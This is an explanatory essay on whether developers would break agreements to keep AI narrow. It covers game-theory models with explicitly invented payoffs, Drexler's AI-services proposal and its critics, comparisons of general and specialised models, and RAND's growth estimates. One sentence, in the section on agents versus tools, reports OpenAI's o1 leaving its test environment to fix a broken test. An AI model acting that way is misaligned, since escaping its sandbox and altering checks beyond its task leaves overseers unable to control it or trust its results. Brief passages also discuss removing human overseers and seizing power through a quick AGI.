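# Competitive incentives to build AGI despite agreements to keep AI narrow

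## What an agreement to keep AI narrow is and when breaking it pays

Narrow AI is software built for one task or a limited set of tasks, such as recognising images, playing chess or predicting the structures of proteins. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds capable people across most cognitive tasks, including new ones. Several large companies are trying to build it. Some researchers and campaigners want developers and governments to keep building narrow systems but promise one another not to build AGI. A narrowness agreement is a promise of this kind, made between companies or in a treaty between states.

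The main objection to an agreement to keep AI narrow concerns incentives. A developer that expects a large advantage from a general system has a reason to break the agreement, and one that expects a rival to break it has a reason to race, meaning to try to finish first even if that adds risk. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that an arms-control treaty on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would be unstable because "breakout" is too easy and a few months' delay could leave a country behind for good. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him to disagree with him. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded similarly to a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, warning that the United States would hand "an enormous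 advantage to China" if it stopped alone. No binding agreement to keep AI narrow appears ever to have been in force, so the evidence on whether one would hold has to come from models, looser promises and treaties on other technologies.

### Generality and autonomy

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should prevent AGI, and he distinguishes narrow systems from general-purpose ones. He calls a system narrow if it needs retraining before it can do anything new. A chess program may play moves that no person could have foreseen, but it can only play chess. A general-purpose system, such as ChatGPT or one of its competitors, handles a wide range of tasks, including some outside its training, and can learn others in use. Some people call language models narrow because they are trained only to predict text. Aguirre thinks this is misleading, since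 predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the training produces a fairly general system. An agreement therefore has to classify systems by what they can do, rather than by what they were trained to do. Developers may not fully know what their systems can do. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, turned out to have abilities that its trainers neither predicted nor intended.

Generality is how many tasks a system can do, and autonomy is how far it acts without a person approving each step. Tool AI, which may be narrow or general, informs or assists people and leaves the acting to them. An agent pursues a goal over many steps and acts on its own. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes agents as AI tools with the power to take action themselves. Aguirre uses "tool AI" more loosely, to include some agents, as long as they stay narrow and people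 can control them.

He defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). His bar for "full" AGI is higher than usual, since it requires doing roughly every human intellectual task at or above expert level, which no single person can do. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep the Future Human on what to build instead, he treats systems with only one of these properties as the least troubling. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. A small language model is general but does not act and is not very capable. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, is highly capable but only at that game. He thinks systems with two of the properties need serious management, and he would use limits on computing power, among other measures, to stop anyone from combining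 all three.

An agreement might restrict generality or autonomy, and the choice greatly affects how easily a party could break it. A strict limit on generality would rule out the chatbots that companies already sell, so signing would mean losing that revenue. A limit on autonomy would allow those products, but it would also leave every signatory close to a breach, because developers can turn a language model into an agent by putting other software around it. Aguirre put the likelihood that human-level agency would come from combining known techniques of this kind at 90%. A company that had only ever built protein predictors would need to do much more work to build such an agent.

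### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

To defect is to break an agreement, openly or in secret, while others keep it or are expected to. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. Its standard way to test whether an agreement can survive defection is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues illustrate this with two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but care most about sitting together. Both going to the same shop is an equilibrium, whichever shop it is, even though one friend would have preferred the other.

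Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950 (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately, and each suspect does better by betraying the other, whether or not the other stays silent. The table below replaces the suspects with two AI developers and ranks each developer's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with developer A's rank first.

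| | B keeps the agreement | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the agreement, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by keeping it, so A defects even if it trusts B completely. If B defects, A gets 2 by defecting and 1 by keeping the agreement, so A still defects. B reasons the same way, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Each gets 2, when each would have got 3 if both had kept the agreement.

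The stag hunt is named for hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch a rabbit alone. Its payoffs rank in the same order as the prisoner's dilemma's, except that the top two are swapped, so each side does better when both cooperate than when it alone defects.

| | B keeps the agreement | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

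Now A wants to keep the agreement if B keeps it, and to defect if B defects. Both keeping it and both defecting are equilibria. The agreement can hold without enforcement if each side is confident enough that the other will keep it.

A stag hunt is a much easier problem than a prisoner's dilemma. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that any change to the payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse does not hold. Much of the argument about AGI agreements is over which of these games the developers are in. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, say that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt.

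### An invented example

The following numbers are made up, and only illustrate how the answer depends on such values. Suppose two developers have agreed to keep their AI narrow. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of them, while winning a race to AGI is worth 10 and losing one is worth 0. A catastrophe, meaning global harm from a system its developers can't control, subtracts 20 from everyone's payoff, including the winner's.

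A developer that trusts its rival to keep the agreement and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 from defecting. Keeping the agreement gives it 1, so it defects. If it put the chance at 40%, it would expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 from defecting, so it would keep the agreement.

Suppose next that this cautious developer expects the other to defect. If it holds back, it is certain to lose the race and still faces the danger, so its expected payoff is 0.6 × 0 − 0.4 × 20 = −8. If it races too, with an even chance of winning, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 20 = −5. So it races, even though it believes the race has a 40% chance of ending in disaster. It reasons that the rival has already created the danger, and that its own choice can affect only who wins if things go well.

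That reasoning fails if a second racer makes the race more dangerous, for instance because each developer then takes fewer precautions. If the chance of catastrophe with both racing is *q*, joining is worth 5 × (1 − *q*) − 20 × *q*, or 5 − 25*q*, which falls below −8 once *q* passes 52%. Above that, the cautious developer does better by holding back, even though it expects to lose the race.

The same sums at three levels of danger, assuming that a second racer adds none, give the following.

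| Believed chance of catastrophe | Both keep | Defect alone | Both race | Keep while the other races | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 7 | 2.5 | −2 | Deadlock |
| 20% | 1 | 4 | 0 | −4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40% | 1 | −2 | −5 | −8 | Stag hunt |

In the top row, where the believed danger is 10%, both developers prefer a race (2.5 each) to an agreement that everybody keeps (1 each). Game theorists call this a Deadlock. With these numbers, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, the label people often give such cases, only when the believed danger reaches 16%, and it becomes a stag hunt above 30%. Any single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is also a Deadlock. Over a whole race, two players who always choose the safe option expect 59 each, and two who never do expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping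 disaster, so both are better off playing safe only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%.

Developers in a Deadlock have no reason to want the agreement, though everyone else might. The public bears the 20 and, in this example, gets none of the 10, so pressure for an agreement would have to come from outside the race.

### What moves the answer

Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: trust in the other side, large shared gains from cooperating, little to lose if the other side cheats, little advantage from cheating, and large shared losses if everyone cheats. An agreement to keep AI narrow is simpler to analyze with four quantities: how much advantage a party thinks AGI would bring, how dangerous it thinks AGI would be, what it expects rivals to do, and how likely a violation is to be caught in time.

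The believed advantage is the value of winning the race minus the value of what narrow AI already provides, and both values are open to argument. If the prize rises from 10 to anything above 15, even the developer that fears a 40% chance of catastrophe defects against a rival it trusts. If narrow systems are worth 5 instead of 1, the stag hunt begins at about a 17% chance of catastrophe instead of 30%, so Aguirre's claim that humanity would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping at tools matters to the incentives as well as the ethics. The first-mover advantage (a gain available only to whoever finishes first) may also be smaller than the developers believe. Askell and colleagues note that a company arriving later can learn from the leader's research and from clearer regulation, and that some business scholars think latecomers often do better. They also note that a sudden leap in capability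 could make the leader's advantage far larger.

Whether breaking the agreement pays also depends on the believed danger, both how likely doom is and how bad it would be compared with winning. The LessWrong post reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. At exactly 10%, the invented numbers above make a Deadlock. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* assumes that a mutual pause is worth nothing to either side and that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, which puts the border of a stag hunt at 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the border falls to 1%. It is natural to trust the direction of this result more than the figures because, as a commenter under the post argued, a leader who hopes that superintelligence will defeat ageing may set a personal value on winning that no estimate of the national interest would capture.

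How much a developer must trust its rivals also depends on the danger. Askell and colleagues weight the payoff of each outcome by the chance that the rival cooperates or defects, and the developer should cooperate if doing so has the higher expected payoff. At 40% danger, keeping the agreement is the better choice if the developer thinks its rival is more likely than not to keep it. At 60% danger, an 18% chance that the rival will keep it is enough. At 20%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so breaking the agreement is better whatever the rival does. Rivals can therefore save an agreement by reassuring each other only if both already think the technology is quite dangerous. A developer that puts the danger at 40% but knows that its rival puts it at 10% should expect the rival to defect, and will race.

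All of these calculations assume that nobody interferes with the defector. Suppose instead that the rival may notice early enough to join the race on equal terms. At 20% danger, a defector expects 4 if it escapes notice and 0 if it doesn't, so defecting is worse than keeping the agreement once the chance of being caught in time exceeds 75%. At 10% danger, the prospect of a race doesn't deter defection, because a defector who is caught still expects 2.5. Deterring it would take a harsher penalty, such as inspectors who can shut the project down and leave the defector with 0, and they would need to catch it more than 86% of the time.

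Detecting a violation in time is the difficult part. When the same parties interact repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can make a prisoner's dilemma behave more like a stag hunt, as Askell and colleagues observe. But Abraham and colleagues treat AGI as something that arrives once and ends the game, which leaves no later round in which to punish anyone, so cheating has to be detected while the system is still being built. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress until they deploy it, because the longer a firm's progress stays hidden, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival can respond.

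Catching a breach also requires some agreement on what counts as one. Askell and colleagues warn that when terms are vague, there may be no clear breach to respond to, and a company can defect unintentionally. A limit on generality seems especially vulnerable to this problem, because a developer could add tasks to a narrow product month by month until it became fairly general, without taking any single step that rivals could identify as the violation.

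## Drexler's AI services and the contest between narrow and general systems

How much a developer can gain by breaking an agreement to keep AI narrow depends on how much work narrow AI would leave undone. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for addressing the dangers of AGI, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) argue that the reward for building a general system grows as narrow AI succeeds. Businesses automate a job when a machine can do it more cheaply, faster or with fewer errors than an employee. Narrow AI lets them automate one task at a time, and engineers often have to heavily modify or redesign a system before it can do another. The remaining tasks require adaptability that narrow systems lack. As narrow AI takes over other work, these tasks make up a growing share of the economy, which strengthens the incentive to build a system that can do them.

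Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 10 of which are odd jobs that only a flexible worker can do. A machine that did the odd jobs instantly would shorten the project by a tenth. If narrow AI had already cut the other 90 hours to 10, the same machine would shorten the project by half, from 20 hours to 10.

Sotala and Yampolskiy don't estimate the size of this effect. Their evidence is mostly that firms and governments wanted more automation. In 2000, for example, the US Congress told the armed forces to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010. The argument also assumes that adapting narrow AI to new work stays slow and expensive. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer better known for nanotechnology, thinks this cost could fall so far that nobody would have a compelling practical reason to build a general agent.

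### Services that build other services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes a model he calls comprehensive AI services. He starts from what customers want AI to do, such as drive a car or prove a theorem, and treats each of these as a service, meaning a task with limited scope and duration. A service can be narrow and still require very broad knowledge. In translation, one of his main examples, the software receives a text and its task ends when it returns the translation. It may need a great deal of knowledge about history, chemistry and psychology to translate well, but it uses that knowledge only for translating.

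Developing AI is also a collection of tasks: interpreting the customer's request, proposing a design, building and testing the system, monitoring it in use and upgrading it. Drexler expects developers to automate these tasks gradually, as researchers had already begun to do with software that searched for better neural-network designs. Better tools then help people make better tools, so progress speeds up without any single program having to rewrite itself.

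If a customer wants something no existing service can do, the development services make a new one, either by training a system for the purpose or by combining existing systems. The whole collection can then take on any task, though no single member can. This would remove Sotala and Yampolskiy's bottleneck. If a narrow system for a new task took an afternoon to make, a factory that changed its products every month would have little use for a machine that could learn anything. The software could stay specialised because the process that makes it would be flexible.

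Drexler next argues that AI services of similar ability would be on sale before anyone could build a self-improving AGI. Such an AGI would need to be very good at developing AI, and its makers would probably have systems with that skill before they had one that was good at everything else. They could use those earlier systems for ordinary product development straight away. The resulting services would also be easier to test than the AGI because each has a defined job. Armies and companies compete over results, so competition alone would give them no reason to prefer the AGI.

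He also thinks specialisation is more efficient. The daily work of organic chemistry has little to do with that of financial management, and a system that merged the two would gain almost nothing. He points to a translation model in which one component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks. During training, those networks came to specialise in different features of language, though nobody had assigned them. Specialised products can also share what they learn. A thousand self-driving cars that pool their experience collect a given amount in a thousandth of the time one car would need, and the developer can spread the cost of training over all of them.

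If Drexler is right, keeping an agreement becomes much more valuable to developers. In the earlier invented example, a developer that put the chance of catastrophe at 10% expected a payoff of 7 from breaking the agreement and 1 from keeping it. If services raised the value of narrow AI to 9, the same developer would keep the agreement even without inspectors.

But Drexler uses "AGI" to mean a single opaque agent that modifies itself and pursues goals in the world. A narrowness agreement would prohibit a broader class of systems, since a system can match capable people across most tasks without being such an agent. His alternative is also general by design: he says the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. A treaty that examined each service separately might permit a collection able to do nearly everything, while one that examined the whole collection might prohibit what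 was supposed to make AGI unnecessary. His argument therefore supports a ban on one kind of agent better than it supports a limit on what AI can do in total.

Drexler thinks people will probably build AGI "unless actively prevented". Scientific curiosity and the old ambition to create a humanlike mind would remain, and AI services would make the project easier. He also sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. So even on his account, an agreement to keep AI narrow would still be needed, though weak practical incentives to build AGI would make it easier to maintain.

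### Agents and the human bottleneck

Drexler does not object to agents with bounded tasks, such as self-driving cars. His critics think competition would push developers beyond such agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI that only informs people will lose to AI that acts, because agents are better at both acting and learning.

Gwern's essay quotes Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of tool AI, who says that tool and agent AIs differ only in their last instruction. Both work out which action would best serve some purpose, but a tool then shows it to the user and an agent carries it out. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores several routes and shows the best one to the driver, who can ignore it. Gwern replies that people want to arrive rather than get good advice about the route.

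The argument about acting rests on Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, better software can at most double the speed. A firm that removes the overseer has no such limit. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where human players work with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later the humans mainly picked among the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, in Gwern's account, many wins came from exploiting the other human's mistakes, including mouse slips.

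Gwern also argues that a learner that can choose its own examples may need far fewer of them. For example, a line of numbered items might change from safe to unsafe at some unknown point. To locate that point to within ε (a small fraction of the line), a learner given random examples needs a number of them proportional to 1/ε. A learner that chooses where to look can test the middle, discard half the line and repeat, so it needs a number proportional to log(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, that is roughly ten tests instead of about a thousand. Gwern applies the same idea to how long a network should work on a problem, which data it should train on and how developers should design it. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves in Go, and became superhuman only after it played against itself and could try positions that had not appeared in human games.

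A short proof also shows that an agent can't do worse than a tool, assuming the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. An agent can always decline to act, which makes it a tool, so it does at least as well and sometimes better. But training an agent is harder to implement and can require much more computing, as Gwern acknowledges, and a company that can't afford the training won't benefit from the higher potential performance. Gwern also acknowledges that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents.

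Gwern's argument about learning is weaker against Drexler's proposal than it may appear, because most of its examples concern choices that a system makes during training or inside a single computation. Drexler's development services can make all of those choices and still deliver a product with a fixed job. He uses some of the same research, in which reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) found new network designs. AlphaGo learned only Go, even though it learned by acting. An agreement that limited generality could therefore still allow this kind of learning.

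The argument about acting is harder to answer. Drexler separates fast decisions from strategic ones, and accepts that missile defence and high-speed trading reward whoever hands control to a machine. Strategic decisions usually allow time to think, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can equally well offer a person several excellent options. He expects senior people to keep their authority because giving it up brings increasing risk for ever smaller benefits.

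In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) doubts that this arrangement would last. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, and another AI carries the advice out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. It might then combine its systems into one and tell it to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous. He also accepts that leaders may lose their posts when more powerful people stop trusting them. Shareholders could well be such people if they see a rival do better without an executive. How long humans stay in control of a company therefore depends partly on whether its competitors have kept humans in control.

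### Whether the services would merge

Ngo accepts that AI services may replace people in most difficult jobs well before any single system can do everything, but he doubts that the services would stay separate. He argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

One of his examples is writing the essay itself, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on a wide range of other knowledge. He can't see how developers would split this work between one service that understands ideas and another that writes essays. People also use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, it would be cheaper to build those once and share them, and cheaper still if the shared system could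 pick up new tasks quickly without retraining. Such a system would be close to AGI. Even if the services stayed separate, one would have to choose and direct the others, which would require broad knowledge of the world and the ability to carry out long plans.

End-to-end training teaches one network to go straight from raw input to final result, without hand-designed steps in between. It had beaten hand-designed systems at several tasks by 2019, and Ngo expected this to continue. In his report, Drexler replies by asking what it would mean to train a single system end to end on conversation, driving and AI research together, when these have different inputs, outputs and measures of success. Researchers were then having trouble transferring skills even between similar video games. Drexler thought a broad system would work better if it drew on separate components that developers had trained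 in depth, though he accepted that those components could be closely connected.

Language models have since answered part of his question. A single model trained on a very large amount of text can converse, write code and discuss medicine, without a separate training run for each. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a forum post written more than four years after the report, says the report's main gap is that it doesn't discuss foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. According to the post, many readers took Drexler to mean that companies would train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy. The post also defends him, noting that the report came out shortly before GPT-2, OpenAI's early language model, and that he was right to expect many AIs rather than one huge system acting as a unit.

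Ngo was therefore closer to the truth about the merging of abilities, since companies did find it cheaper to build the shared ones once. But a shared foundation doesn't require a single agent, so Drexler has kept most of his model. His update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, extends it to language models and still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. In a later article, *Orchestrating Intelligence*, he points to Biomni, a biomedical research system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. The group that built it also had specialised knowledge, and Drexler stresses that the combination can do far more than any part.

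Biomni is good evidence that specialised software remains useful when general models are available. But it relies on a general language model to choose among its 150 tools, much like the overseer that Ngo predicted, so it does little to show that a world limited to narrow AI could have an equivalent system. If a treaty prohibited the general model, the tools would still work, but biologists would have to direct them.

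### A quick route to dominance

Readers of Drexler's report raised a different objection in online discussion. Even if services could do everything an AGI could do, someone might still build an AGI in the hope of taking control before anyone could stop them. Showing that services are just as useful doesn't remove this motive, because it concerns relative power.

Drexler considers hostile superintelligent agents and proposes that people use advanced services beforehand to build up defences: simulated contests between attackers and defenders, surveillance of dangerous physical capabilities, and security systems with far greater resources than any attacker. He says that enormous ability would let an agent dominate only if it had an effective monopoly on that ability, and that in a world that had prepared, a superintelligent agent would be one powerful actor among many.

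This plan needs time, but critics asked why someone wouldn't connect a planning service to one that carries out plans, give both internet access, and have an AGI almost as soon as the services existed. Defenders of the model replied that such an agent would be little stronger than the services everybody else was using, so it couldn't take over. They also thought long-term planning might be unusually difficult, because the training methods of the time produced systems that optimised over short periods.

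Neither reply settles the matter. If an AGI would be barely stronger than the surrounding services, it is unclear why the world would need such elaborate preparations against it. And systems like Biomni show that developers can connect a general planner to many tools without a conceptual breakthrough, although running biomedical software is far from seizing power. The objection also depends on developers believing that a short lead would be decisive, because those who don't believe this have much less reason to try for one.

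AI services could also set off a race. Drexler notes that if AI progress accelerates steeply and depends on private tools, wide gaps could open between competitors, with the strongest capabilities concentrated in one leader. A company might keep every product narrow and still rush to be the first to automate AI research. An agreement covering only finished products would not prevent this race, because the advantage would come from the services that develop AI.

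### General models against specialised ones

Drexler and his critics were mostly arguing about systems that nobody had built. Researchers have since compared general and specialised models on the same problems, which tests at least part of the dispute.

In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, an early comparison in medicine, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 against models trained further on medical material. They left GPT-4 unchanged and worked on the prompts. For each exam question, their software found similar questions in a training set and showed them to GPT-4 with reasoning GPT-4 had written for them earlier. It then asked the exam question several times, reordering the answer options each time, and took the most consistent answer. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 scored 90.2%, while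 Google's medical model, Med-PaLM 2, had scored 86.5%. GPT-4 also scored higher on the other eight question sets in the comparison.

This result is now old, and the two models differed less than their labels suggest. Google made Med-PaLM 2 by training PaLM 2, a general language model, further on medicine, and GPT-4 was given medical examples in its prompts. The study shows that a strong general model with good prompts could beat a tuned version of another general model, but it did not test a system trained only on medicine.

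OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) comes closer to a controlled comparison, because all the systems come from one company. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI trained its general reasoning model o1 further on programming to make o1-ioi, which it entered in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Engineers also designed a procedure by hand for the contest, which divided each problem into its scored parts, generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part, grouped those that behaved alike, and ranked them to decide which 50 to submit. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, without that procedure.

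| System | Adaptation for contests | Olympiad score with 50 submissions per problem | Rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | None | Not reported | 1673 |
| o1-ioi | Extra training and a hand-designed procedure | 213 | 2214 |
| o3 | None | 395.64 | 2724 |

Specialising helped o1-ioi, which did far better than o1 on Codeforces. It would also have scored 362 points at the Olympiad, above the gold threshold of about 360, if the rules had let it submit 10,000 programs per problem. One generation later, the general model did better without the special procedure. It had also learned to write simple, slow programs to check its faster ones, so it did on its own some of what engineers had designed for o1-ioi.

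The comparison shows that an advantage from specialisation can be brief when general models are improving quickly. A company deciding where to spend its money would notice that the work on o3 improved many products, while the work on o1-ioi helped with one kind of contest. The comparison doesn't show how o3 would have scored if OpenAI had specialised it too, though extra training and a good procedure might have raised its score further.

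At the International Mathematical Olympiad, general systems caught up with narrow ones within a year. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two narrow systems on the problems. AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and AlphaGeometry 2 solves geometry problems. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

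In 2025 an advanced version of Google's general model Gemini read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary English, and scored 35, enough for gold, within the students' time limit. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental reasoning model. Seed-Prover, a specialised system from the Chinese company ByteDance that works in Lean, also proved five of the six problems, but took longer than the contest allowed.

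By that point the general models were faster and more convenient, while the specialised prover produced proofs that a machine could check, which some customers will pay for. The Gemini entry wasn't purely general, since Google had given it a collection of good solutions and some advice on approaching Olympiad problems. Even so, Google moved from a specialised entry to a general one and got a better result. This fits what some of Drexler's early critics expected, that structured systems would come first and unified ones would replace them as computing power grew.

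### Where specialised models keep an edge

All three contests take place in text, code or mathematical notation, which suits language models. Predicting the shape of a protein is different. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and smaller molecules. Its developers trained it on known molecular structures, and it outputs the positions of atoms. A chatbot can explain what AlphaFold does or run it for a user, but that doesn't mean the chatbot can replace it.

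Weather forecasting is similar. Google DeepMind's GenCast, a model trained on decades of weather data, was more accurate than the main ensemble forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. An ensemble runs many slightly different forecasts to estimate how uncertain the weather is. In February 2025 the European Centre began running its own AI model alongside its physics-based one. The Centre estimates that the AI model uses about a thousand times less energy per forecast.

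These successes show how valuable narrow AI can be, but they are improvements over physics simulations, since general language models haven't seriously competed in these fields. Drexler's account of specialised components would suggest that narrow AI's lead may last, because the data are large grids of numbers or molecular structures and the training goal is exact. But it may last only until somebody has a commercial reason to train a general model on such data. In the meantime, a company that wants protein structures or forecasts has little reason to break a narrowness agreement.

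Specialised models can also be much more efficient to run. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) at the chip company Nvidia argue that agents should use small models for most of their routine work. They estimate that running a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than running one with 70 to 175 billion. Theirs is a position paper, and the estimate covers running a single model, not the total cost of building and maintaining dozens of them.

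Training a small model for a task saves money only if the task comes up often enough. Suppose a large model costs 1 cent per use, a small one costs a twentieth of that, and training and testing the small model for a particular job costs $20,000. A company would recover the $20,000 after about 2.1 million uses. A bank that sorts millions of messages a month would therefore do better to train the small model, while a lawyer with an unusual question would do better to use the large one.

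This is a milder form of Sotala and Yampolskiy's bottleneck. Narrow systems are cheapest for common tasks, but general systems have the advantage on rare and new tasks, where nobody will pay for special training. Drexler's development services would reduce the $20,000 cost, making narrow systems the cheapest option for more tasks. If the cost fell to almost nothing, few tasks would be left for the general model.

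### Does general beat narrow?

General models have beaten specialised rivals at medical exam questions and programming, and matched or passed them at Olympiad mathematics. A narrowness agreement would sacrifice more capability than the difference in scores, because most of those rivals were also built on general models. Med-PaLM 2 was a tuned version of PaLM 2, and o1-ioi was a tuned version of o1. Even the small models that Belcak and colleagues recommend are language models, and their method specialises them using records of larger models' work. A strict limit on generality would rule out both the general models and the specialised ones built on them. It would still allow AlphaFold and GenCast, which show how much narrow systems can do when the task is well defined and good data exist.

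However, all of these results come from a period in which companies spent far more on general models than on narrow ones, so they can't show how good narrow AI would become if an agreement redirected that money to it. This weakens any claim that stopping at narrow AI would put most of the benefits of AI out of reach. It matters less to a developer considering cheating, which would compare its options as they are now. Such a developer would probably care less about a higher score on any one test than about making one investment that pays off in many markets, including markets that don't exist yet.

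### Do agents beat tools?

None of the three contests compared an agent with a tool. The evidence for agents is mostly examples such as trading and chess, and what companies have chosen to build. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI laboratories are making their systems more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense. It also recounts how OpenAI's o1 left its test environment to fix a broken test. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the development of superintelligence, so they have an interest in presenting the trend as strong, but their account of the business motive agrees with Gwern's. The o1 anecdote is little evidence of how much more money an agent would earn than a tool. RAND, the research institute, has tried to estimate the economic side of that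 question.

Agents have the clearest advantage where decisions must be quick, or where people can no longer improve on what the machine proposes. The advantage is weaker in medicine or military strategy, where mistakes have serious consequences and there is time for somebody to check. Many profitable agents could also be narrow. A trading program or a self-driving car can act without human approval for each step, and can do so without being able to write essays. A treaty that limited generality but allowed such agents would still let companies that complied capture much of the value that Gwern describes.

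A treaty that allowed general models but required them to remain tools would face more pressure, because its signatories would always be close to a breach, and whenever they waited for a human to approve a step, they would see what they could gain by removing the human. In Karnofsky's terms, they would breach the treaty by changing the last instruction, so that the software carried out the action it had previously only displayed.

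## RAND's estimates of what general systems are worth

Whoever keeps AI narrow gives up what general agents would have earned. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, estimates this loss for a whole economy by comparing two imagined futures between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI consists of specialised systems that help people work. In Agent World, AI can do any job at least as well as a person and can copy itself, so it can replace workers and researchers. Gwern had argued that agents would beat tools, and the report tries to quantify the difference.

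### How the growth model works

Sytsma starts from a standard model in which an economy's output depends on its capital (such as machines and buildings), its labour and its technology. In Tool World, output *Y* is

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *L*)^0.65

where *K* is capital, *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the number of human workers. Doubling the capital alone raises output by 27%, and doubling the workers alone raises it by 57%. Agent World adds *N* agents, each of which does the work of *w* people:

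*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × (*L* + *w* × *N*))^0.65

Nobody knows what *w* would be, so he tries values from 1 to 10. At 10, an agent works around the clock, about four times a person's hours, and gets a little over twice as much done per hour.

Technology improves through research, and each advance is harder to find than the last. In Tool World, AI makes human researchers 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, agents do research themselves, and each is worth between 1 and 20 people.

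Suppose a country has 100 researchers. Tools that make each of them 50% more productive give it the equivalent of 150, and it would need another 100 people to reach 300. If it instead adds 50 agents that each do the work of four people, it has the equivalent of 300, and it can reach 500 by buying hardware for 50 more. Adding people is slower, because the population in the model grows by only 0.5% to 0.7% a year.

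The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the country buys and how many agents each unit of hardware can run. In the simulations, spending on this hardware ranges from 0.3% to 10% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year), and the hardware price falls by 15% a year. Starting some time between 2026 and 2030, agents also help create more agents, so each unit of hardware supports more of them as computing gets cheaper. Agent World therefore has a loop that Tool World lacks, in which agents raise output, part of the output buys hardware, and the hardware runs more agents.

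### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations of the uncertain values.

| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average size of the economy in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median difference of 2.6 points. By 2045 its economy was about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's on average, though other passages of the report give "three times" and "nearly four times". In about 2% of runs Tool World grew faster, by roughly 0.1 points a year. In those runs the agents were inefficient and had little hardware to run on.

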